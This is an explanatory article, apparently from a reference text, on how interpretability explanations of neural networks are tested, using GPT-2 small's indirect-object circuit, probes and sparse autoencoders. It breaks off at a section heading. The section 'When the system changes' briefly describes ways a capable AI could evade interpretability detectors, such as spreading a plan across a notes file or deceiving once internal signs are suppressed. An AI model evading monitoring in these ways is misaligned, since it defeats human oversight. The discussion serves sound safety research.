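# Testing interpretability explanations and the assumptions behind them

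## What an interpretability explanation claims and what it assumes

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, so developers can build a network without understanding how it works. An interpretability explanation is a claim about what happens between input and output, such as that the network holds a certain piece of information at a certain stage, or that some of its components carry out the steps of an algorithm.

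*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of arriving at such a claim. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept they already have in mind and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Either way, the claim can fit all the data they collected and still be false of the network.

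### One sentence in GPT-2 small

Researchers have tried many interpretability methods on one small task, indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, and Mary, the indirect object, occurs once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the task to study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. The task appeals to researchers partly because a person can write down a procedure for it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

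GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through 12 layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The lists are the network's activations, one for every token at every layer. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's list to another's, and a block that works on each list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final token (here "to") into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

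Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a researcher claims the network represents internally. Examples are "the indirect object is Mary" and "the repeated name came second in the opening clause."

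The simplest way to look for a feature is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The researcher could record the activation at the final "to" for a few thousand sentences, label each with its indirect object, and fit a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. If the classifier names the right person on new sentences, this shows only that information about the indirect object is present at that layer, not that any later layer uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation, and places a successful probe near the bottom.

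The researcher also decides which property to probe for, and that choice can determine the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the black-or-white probes would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

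A more ambitious claim is that a particular subset of a network's components and connections, called a circuit, carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In their account, "duplicate token" heads at the second "John" detect that the word has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads carry this signal to the final token, where it steers attention away from John. "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four more groups of heads support these steps, stand in for them or, surprisingly, make the right answer less likely.

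The evidence for a circuit comes from interfering with the network, for instance by ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name was repeated but preserves the information that a name was there. When they ablated every attention head outside the circuit's 26 in this way and left the non-attention blocks intact, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

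In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on the Mary sentence and on a copy with two other names, inserts one head's activation from the first run into the second, and recomputes everything downstream. If the output moves towards "Mary", that head carried information that affected the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for every head at the final token, and patching one head in layer 9 closed the whole gap between the two runs. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using a narrower variant, path patching, which changes only what a chosen later component receives from the head.

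### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space. This geometric picture underlies the linear representation hypothesis, which is the assumption that a network stores features as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. Sharkey and colleagues describe the hypothesis in two parts. Combining concepts means adding their directions, and a concept's intensity is the length of its contribution. In the weak version, networks store some features this way. In the strong version, they store all features this way, but counterexamples to this already exist.

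A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active.

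A toy case shows why this can work. Suppose a layer consists of a single number and must represent two features, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. A ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active at once and partly cancel. Shi and colleagues report that, as the features become rarer, such a decoder comes arbitrarily close to recovering both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that almost all features are inactive on any given input.

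Taken together, the two hypotheses say that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sparse sum of feature directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions, their number $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions, and the coefficients $a_j$ are never negative and mostly zero.

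There is decent evidence that something like this equation holds for the running task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) computed the directions from labels. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" was the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. The paper then approximated each activation in the circuit as the overall average plus three directions, one each for the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names. More than 80% of the time, subtracting one direction and adding another, for instance to change the indirect object, gave the same prediction as inserting the real activation from the altered sentence. The paper also found that the choice of these three properties mattered a lot.

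Usually nobody has the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of coefficients $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient $z_j$ by a learned direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds up the results (plus a constant) to give a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The standard training objective is to minimise

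$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

- $\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalises inaccuracy.
- $\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It pushes most coefficients to zero.
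- $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the activations in the training data.

Makelov and colleagues also hold every $\mathbf{d}_j$ to length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active coefficients instead. The objective has no term for meaning or for what the network does with the activation afterwards. Makelov and colleagues call this objective a substitute for the real goal, which nobody can optimise directly because the true features are unknown.

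The usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations is explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

The numerator is the error of the reconstruction and the denominator is the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than that guess, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

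Munigety trained a small SAE, with 1,024 directions, on GPT-2 small's layer-9 activations at the final token. For each of the 16 names in the sentences, at least one direction had a high coefficient (30 to 52 on average) when that name was the indirect object and a low one (0 to 7) when it was the subject. One of these directions was for "Mary", so on the running sentence the SAE's output amounts to the claim that the activation contains a lot of "Mary is the indirect object".

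That statement covers only part of the activation. The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance, but the 15 most name-selective directions together explained only 31%. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on sentences where its name was the answer. With all 15 removed, GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher logit in 98% of sentences. Munigety also trained the SAE only on sentences of this one form, in which the names were among the few things that varied, so its dictionary was almost bound to contain names.

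### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes an unfaithful explanation of how the model reached it.

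People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. They would have to compare it with the model's real process, and if they already knew that process, they would not need an explanation. They can only judge whether the explanation makes sense to them, which is a judgment of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings from any test of faithfulness, and they exclude usefulness too. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked.

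*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer about the indirect-object circuit from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. The answer is fluent and broadly right about the name mover and S-inhibition heads, but it takes its list of heads from published reports. It credits this work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues did it at Redwood Research and Berkeley. A reader who knows the literature can catch that error, but can't tell from the prose alone whether an explanation was assembled from earlier publications or based on measurements of the network.

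A failed explanation from the running task shows the same problem in a researcher's own data. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences and looked for SAE features that were more active on its 61 failures than on its 239 successes. They counted a success only when the next word was exactly the right name, which is stricter than preferring "Mary" to "John". The strongest feature had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its public label, written by a language model, was "cryptographic keys". The label seemed to fit the failures, because the network got wrong 42 of the 45 sentences about handing over "the keys" but only 7.5% of the others. The obvious explanation was that the word "keys" activates a direction for encryption, which then disrupts the choice of name.

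They tested this by removing the feature on those 45 sentences, which should have raised accuracy if the explanation was right. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Nothing in the wording of the encryption explanation had suggested that it would fail this test. A linear classifier on the raw activations predicted failure as well as the top hundred SAE features did. When they regenerated the sentences with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time, but the model still had trouble with "the keys". The true cause may lie in an earlier layer or in several features at once. The scoring may also explain the failures, because any first word other than the right name counted as wrong, and "the" is a natural continuation of "gave the keys to".

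Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, so on some inputs it will not match what the network does. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs than declare it faithful or not.

### How an assumption enters

The encryption story is about directions because it came from an SAE. An SAE's decoder can only add up directions, so every SAE returns a list of directions, whether or not the network computes with them. GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week around a circle, according to work that Lee and colleagues review. If it did the same with names, an SAE would cover the circle with several directions, each active for the names along one stretch of it. A reader could find a sensible label for every direction, and explained variance could be high. Even when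 the true features are directions, an SAE can miss most of them. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

So "GPT-2 small stores the indirect object as a direction" is a framing assumption and cannot be a finding of the SAE. A framing assumption is a belief about how networks represent or compute things, without which the explanation doesn't follow from its data. Makelov and colleagues' experiments with labelled directions give this assumption some independent support, but many studies have no such support for theirs. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and found that a substantial fraction of the work they reviewed invokes the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools.

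*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists several assumptions behind other methods. Researchers who ablate what a probe has found assume that the ablation removes the whole concept. Those who patch a component assume that the change does not activate an idle parallel route. GPT-2 small has such routes. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who saw only that 5% drop might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

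The first step is to write down the claim, its assumptions and what would refute it. Next come tests of whether the network stores concepts in the assumed form, comparisons with random networks and random features, interventions, and a search for rival explanations. Explanations in ordinary language then need separate checks. The last two checks test whether a tool can find behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and whether an explanation predicts behaviour that nobody planted.

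## Stating the claim, its assumptions and what would refute it

"GPT-2 small represents the indirect object at layer 9" could mean several things. It could mean that a probe can read the name from the activations there, that changing those activations changes the output, or that on one particular sentence the network would have answered "John" if those activations had been different. A researcher who doesn't specify which meaning is intended before the experiment can later pick whichever one suits the results.

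The procedure below combines Lin and Liu's proposed disclosure rules with a checklist from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

1. Say whether the claim is about an association, the effect of an intervention or a counterfactual. Name the exact quantity, the model and the range of inputs.
2. Name the method and check that it can support a claim of that kind. If it can't, run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb.
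3. List the assumptions that lead from the method's result to the claim, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. Name a result that would refute the claim, as a number where possible, before looking at the data.
5. For each assumption, say what would remain of the claim if the assumption were false.

Whether a claim holds can depend on exactly which quantity it names. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital model that labels patients' descriptions of their symptoms as urgent or not. Researchers patch its components and report that several of them raise the probability of "urgent". Auditors get similar results on new prompts. But when they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components have no effect or favor "non-urgent". Both measurements can be correct. Suppose patching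 moves "urgent" from 20% to 30% and "non-urgent" from 30% to 45%, with the extra probability coming from irrelevant words. Both probabilities have risen by half, so the logit difference hasn't changed. The logit difference is the right measure here because the claim was about a choice between the two labels.

Fixing a numerical threshold in advance prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defends thresholds on this ground and credits three of its most useful results to claims that missed theirs. But a threshold only restrains the researcher, and a false claim can still pass if a rival explanation would meet the threshold just as easily.

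### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues take their three levels of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests.

At the level of association, researchers only observe the model. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. At the level of intervention, they change the activations. If the refusal rate changes, they can say that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts they tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as the claim that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that had tricked it into helping.

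Even a strong association can't establish the effect of an intervention. An earlier layer might compute something that shapes the activations a probe reads and also causes refusal by a separate route. The probe would then be highly accurate, but editing those activations would not change refusal. More data for the probe doesn't help, because its accuracy is the same whether or not the activations cause refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with how much the task depends on that property.

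An average effect doesn't show how an intervention changed individual cases. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and 50 after researchers ablate a head. The model may have started refusing ten more prompts and changed nothing else, or it may have started refusing thirty and stopped refusing twenty. The average effect is the same, but the ablation would have prevented 10 of the 60 original failures in the first case and 30 in the second.

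If a network's weights are fixed and nothing is random, the prompt determines the whole run, so rerunning it with one activation replaced exactly answers a counterfactual about raw activations. Counterfactuals about patients always depend on a model of what the doctor didn't observe, because a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues hold networks to the same standard. They argue that a researcher must infer the hidden factors behind the original run, make the change, and recompute with those factors fixed, and that ordinary patching supplies only the change. That standard seems too strict for claims about raw activations.

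The same difficulty arises with concepts. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no answer until somebody decides which activations count as recognition, and that decision requires further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read 50 papers and graded 186 claims, once for the level of the method and once for the level of the wording. In 53.5% of the claims it could grade, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

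These numbers are uncertain. Seven language models, including a new run of Claude Opus 4.5, later graded the same claims with a fixed set of instructions, and the share they marked as overreaching ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. The instructions are also inconsistent, because "encodes" counts as a counterfactual verb in the grading guide, while "X encodes Y" counts as an association in the checklist for authors. Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how readers could misunderstand papers, and explicitly not whether the findings are wrong. It is better to avoid "encodes" and report what happened, for instance that a linear probe read the name correctly in 95% of new sentences.

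### What each method assumes

Lin and Liu list assumptions for four families of methods. In one of these, causal abstraction, the researcher starts with an algorithm that the network may implement. They learn an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap those parts between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

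| Method | Assumptions | Usual score, and what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every route that matters. Patching doesn't activate an idle parallel route. The output measure captures the behaviour in question. | Change in logit difference. The change may have travelled by an idle or parallel route. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the network's own features. Those features don't break down into simpler ones. Each stands for one concept. None that affects behaviour is missing. | Change in behaviour when researchers activate a feature. This shows that the direction matters, but not that it is a basic unit. |
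| Causal abstraction | The match between activations and variables holds under intervention. The search found a real match and not a statistical accident. | Share of swaps that give the predicted output. An optimiser can reach a high score with a spurious match. |
| Probing followed by ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept. | Size of the ablation effect. A null effect may mean that the network spreads the concept widely. |

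Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. Larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones lack, and patching can produce the expected change through a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and put its assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. For each core assumption, authors would have to provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails, or at least a statement of what would count against the assumption. These rules apply only to papers that use causal language, so an author can avoid them by describing the findings in non-causal terms.

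By these rules, Wang and colleagues should have declared the three patching assumptions in the table when they proposed their indirect-object circuit. They did report that other heads take over when the name movers are removed, so Lin and Liu's further criticism that the paper never engaged with the problem of parallel routes is unfair. However, the paper didn't list its assumptions, so readers couldn't see which one this finding weakened.

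Lin and Liu ran a two-stage audit to show that the gap is common. In the first stage, one coder searched the main texts of ten prominent papers, which Lin and Liu had picked deliberately rather than at random. No paper had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and none ran a test that could have falsified a core assumption. Five treated a validation score as causal support without saying what else the causal claim required.

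In the second stage, two people independently coded 30 papers, and again neither found a section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, date, venue and type of method, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. A count of zero was therefore almost inevitable, and it supports only the narrower claim that the abstracts don't highlight such assumptions.

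The coders also disagreed about disclosure. They gave the same code to 57% of papers, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.14. Alpha drops below kappa when coders use the labels at different rates, so one coder evidently credited papers with disclosure more often than the other. An additional coder's labels matched the settled ones even less, with a kappa of 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement proves their point, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. They may be right, but a vague coding rule applied to abstracts would also produce this disagreement.

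The low agreement only slightly weakens the finding about dedicated sections, because the dispute was over whether informal remarks about limitations count as partial disclosure. But it rules out any estimate of how many papers disclose partially. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substitute a validation score for a causal argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The reliable part of the audit is therefore one person's reading of ten hand-picked papers. This is enough to show that some well-known work omits the list, but not to estimate how common the omission is.

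### Whether validation can identify an explanation

Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence and the standard of validity together rule out every other explanation. The slogan is right about any single score. For example, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but that score doesn't rule out that another set of heads would have done as well.

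Lin and Liu's disclosure norm goes too far as a general rule. They borrow it from econometrics, where researchers often have to state assumptions because they can't run the experiment that would test them. People who study networks usually can, because they can change any activation and rerun the network. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit difference dropped only slightly. That ordinary validation score refuted the assumption that no other heads could do the same job. A score narrows down the explanation whenever rival explanations predict a different score.

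The comparison is as important as the score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, gives the example of a block in layer 8 that scores 0.48 on a swapping test for subject–verb agreement. To tell whether that score is impressive or worthless, a researcher needs the scores of random directions and of an untrained network, the score on an unrelated task, and the results with other random seeds.

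Some researchers doubt that stating claims, assumptions and refuting evidence matters if a method works. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals and judge their work by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the stand-in task but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed. Their reply is a good one for anyone who wants to rely on a result outside the test conditions, but someone who only needs a classifier for the data they already have can ignore it.

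### A control that removes the variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a rule for choosing the comparison. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure in a version that preserves everything they can preserve except the identity of the variable they are studying. Only the excess counts as evidence:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention that supposedly works through the variable $C$, $I_0$ is the matched intervention without the variable's identity, and $\Delta$ is the effect on the output.

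Eftekharizadeh put a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the cause of the shift was known. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The question was whether the computation behind the explanation still depended on the expert's supposed choice.

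One experiment patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice. Patching in activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained. Without this comparison, the 0.194 would look like a modest causal effect.

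A direction fitted to predict which option the expert had named gave a more persuasive result. In one model it explained about 95% of the relevant variation in new data, and editing activations along it produced the largest effect in the study. In all three repetitions, it also beat a random direction with the same statistical geometry as the activations. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels, and this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The rule fixed beforehand required the control's share to be reliably below 50%, so the result failed, though it would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only control.

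Failing such a control refutes an argument for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The explanation might depend on the expert's choice through a different subspace, or through components nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established". A researcher should therefore write down separately which results would refute the claim and which would only leave it without support.

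Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the tested direction differed in size from those along the control. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so the effect may have come more from agreement than from the option named. The 50% threshold is also a judgment, but it is credible because Eftekharizadeh set it before seeing the test data and didn't change it.

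### Grading the evidence

A grading scheme is meant to turn a collection of such results into a verdict. The simplest kind rates whole methods. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) marks four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. SAEs get a "no" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Readings of attention weights fail on all three. The fourth family, networks built to pass their predictions through named concepts, does well on falsifiability but fails on prediction. These marks give a rough warning, but a careful SAE study gets the same marks as a careless one.

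Mechanistic Validity grades individual claims, on five kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is about whether the claim is coherent and falsifiable.
- Internal validity depends on whether interventions have shown a causal role.
- External validity concerns how far and how predictably the effect extends.
- Measurement validity covers the reliability of the instrument and its margin over baselines.
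- Interpretive validity is a matter of whether the wording fits the evidence.

A claim's weakest dimension determines its grade. The grades, from weakest to strongest, are "proposed", "causally suggestive", "mechanistically supported", "triangulated" and "validated (within scope)".

Under this scheme, a claim that a network represents something is only "proposed" when the evidence is a successful probe. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing raises the rating to "causally suggestive" if researchers also intervene along the probe's direction, and to "mechanistically supported" if they then add a control with random labels and get the same answer from an independent method. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on the indirect-object circuit rates that much-studied circuit only "causally suggestive" for internal validity. There is good evidence that the circuit's heads are necessary and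 sufficient, but weaker evidence that they serve this task specifically and that nothing else explains the effects.

The top grade goes to results such as the explanation of a one-layer network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out what every component does. They also confirmed a new quantitative prediction, that the network's confidence would rise and fall periodically, and showed that the mechanism fails on multiplication, which is outside the claimed scope. The grade drops if someone later finds an unexplained component within that scope.

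Any such grade depends on judgment, and the disagreements in the two audits above suggest that graders would often reach different verdicts. The weakest-dimension rule at least makes it harder for a claim to earn a good grade from one very high score.

Automated checking brings a different risk. Lan and colleagues built a tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight of them, failing the two on repeating runs with different seeds and on what happens when two components tie for removal. The tool checks whether the text reports the right kinds of evidence, so a fluent explanation could pass even if the experiments it reported were done badly or never run. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality and recommend treating it as one consideration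 among many.

### The form filled in for an invented claim

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customer emails. A researcher trains an SAE on the model's layer-16 activations and picks the feature, number 4112, that best separates 500 emails people labelled angry from 500 they labelled calm. When the researcher subtracts this feature, the model apologises less. The researcher writes in a draft paper, "The model encodes the customer's anger in feature 4112, which makes it apologise."

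The sentence combines a claim about what the feature responds to, a claim about what it does, and a suggestion that it is the model's own unit for anger. Nothing in the experiment supports the suggestion, so the researcher drops it and fills in the form for the two claims.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English complaint emails, subtracting feature 4112 at layer 16 lowers the share of replies with an apology by at least 10 percentage points. The feature is more active when the customer is angry. |
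| Kind of claim | Effect of an intervention, for the apologies. Association, for the anger. No claim about single emails or about other routes to an apology. |
| Method | Ablation on 1,000 new emails. Comparison of the feature's activity on angry and calm emails about the same problems. |
| Assumptions | (a) The edit doesn't disrupt the model in general. (b) Anger drives the feature, and not something that accompanies it, such as a demand for a refund. (c) Counting apologies captures the behaviour of interest. |
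| Would refute it | Apologies fall by less than 10 points, or the feature is equally active on calm emails. |
| Would leave it unsupported | A control feature, chosen by the same procedure from shuffled labels and subtracted in equal amounts, produces at least half the fall. |
| What survives | If (a) fails, only the association with anger. If (b) fails, the effect of subtracting this direction, without the label. If (c) fails, an effect on the use of certain words. |

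If another SAE splits the feature into several, the measured effect of subtracting this direction is still valid. The split would count against the claim that the feature is a basic unit, but the researcher has already dropped that claim.

A false explanation could still pass. For example, the feature might track how likely the customer is to cancel. Angry customers threaten to cancel more often than calm ones with the same problem, so the feature would be more active on angry emails, and subtracting it could well reduce apologies by more than the control does. Every entry in the table would then support the label even though it was wrong. The form protects only against alternative explanations that its author thought of, which is a good reason to have somebody else fill in the assumptions as well.

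### When the system changes

All of these tests need a network that stays the same while researchers work on it. Anyone who plans to rely on an explanation later also assumes that the structure it describes will still exist and still matter after the system has changed. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think the field assumes, without admitting it, that the structures it studies will remain stable as AI systems become more capable and will continue to predict whether those systems are safe.

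The critics describe several ways these assumptions could fail. In each, the behaviour that people worry about persists while the structure underlying it changes. The mildest requires no change to the network itself. A probe may detect planning reliably until a developer gives the model a file for notes. The model can then write its plan there a line at a time, so that no single pass through the network contains much of a plan to detect. A new architecture could also make existing tools useless, especially if AI systems design it without regard for whether people can read it. A system that modifies itself might change faster than anyone can study it. And if developers suppress the internal signs of deception, a capable system may come to deceive in a form that their detectors miss.

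The best reply is that this objection defeats only claims that never stated their scope. In Mechanistic Validity, even the highest grade, *Verdict Tier 5*, covers only one model, one class of inputs and one kind of explanation. Extending the explanation to a larger model is a new claim that needs its own validation. Researchers can also rerun their tests on successive versions of a model to learn which kinds of change tend to leave an explanation valid. Joshi and colleagues point to transportability theory, a part of causal inference used to determine when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another, given a statement of how the two differ.

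This reply works well for changes that developers make and know about, such as new weights or new tools. It is much weaker for a system that changes while in use or is under pressure to evade the test. It also assumes that the old tests can still run on the new system, which a different architecture may prevent. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted the theory, and they leave showing that it can predict failures in advance to future work.

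The critics are right that no experiment on the current network can show that an explanation will still hold after the network changes, but the explanation can still be useful for the current network. The form for feature 4112 needs one more row, listing the changes after which the claim shouldn't be relied on until someone retests it: new weights, a new system prompt, access to tools, or a memory that persists between emails.

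## Testing whether concepts are stored in the assumed form

In the customer-email example, the researcher dropped the suggestion that feature 4112 is the model's own unit for anger. Studies that treat an SAE's output as a list of what a network represents can't drop that suggestion, because it is their main claim. It combines three assumptions:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number $c_i(x)$ gives its value on input $x$.
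2. Each feature is linearly readable, so a weighted sum of the activation's numbers comes close to $c_i(x)$.
3. The activation is nothing but the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.

Even if concepts are one-dimensional and linearly readable, a layer's activation need not be the sum of their directions. Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, an animal's size and its furriness. Every input is either a bear, with activation (1, 1), or an elephant, with activation (1, −1). "Bear" is half the sum of the two numbers, which is 1 for bears and 0 for elephants. "Elephant" is half their difference. Size, furriness, "bear" and "elephant" are therefore all one-dimensional and linearly readable. But for a bear, adding the directions for size (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (1, 1) gives (2, 2), twice the real activation.

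Suppose a network represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. A dictionary of attributes alone would reconstruct every activation perfectly, and so would a dictionary of animals alone. The choice matters when a researcher tries to explain what later layers do. One part of the network looks up facts about elephants, and another uses size, for houses as well as animals. With the animal dictionary, the part that uses size seems to depend on a thousand weak connections. With the attribute dictionary, the elephant lookup seems to depend on fifty connections. Combining the two into a dictionary of 1,050 directions doesn't help. The coefficients must shrink for the weighted directions to add up to the activation, so they no longer equal the values that later layers use.

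One objection is that an elephant in this network is only a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. The network couldn't represent an elephant without its usual attributes, but a researcher who listed only the attributes would still find it hard to recognise the part that looks up elephants. Because the example is a thought experiment, it shows that the third assumption needs its own test, but isn't evidence that language models break it.

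| Assumption | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One number per feature | Average the activations for many values of the concept and look at their shape. Check whether real inputs fall between the averages. | The averages lie on a curve, and the positions in between have a meaning. |
| Linear readability | Compare a linear and a non-linear probe on values that neither saw in training. | The non-linear probe does much better. |
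| One dictionary that adds up | Work out from the weights which directions later components read, and look for them in the dictionary. | A component reads a direction that the dictionary can express only by combining many entries. |
| Training finds that dictionary | Retrain the SAE with other seeds, sizes and data. Train the same design on artificial data with known features. | Features don't return, or the SAE misses the known ones. |

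A failed probe can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong property, as the black-or-white probes on the Othello network showed.

### The strong feature hypothesis

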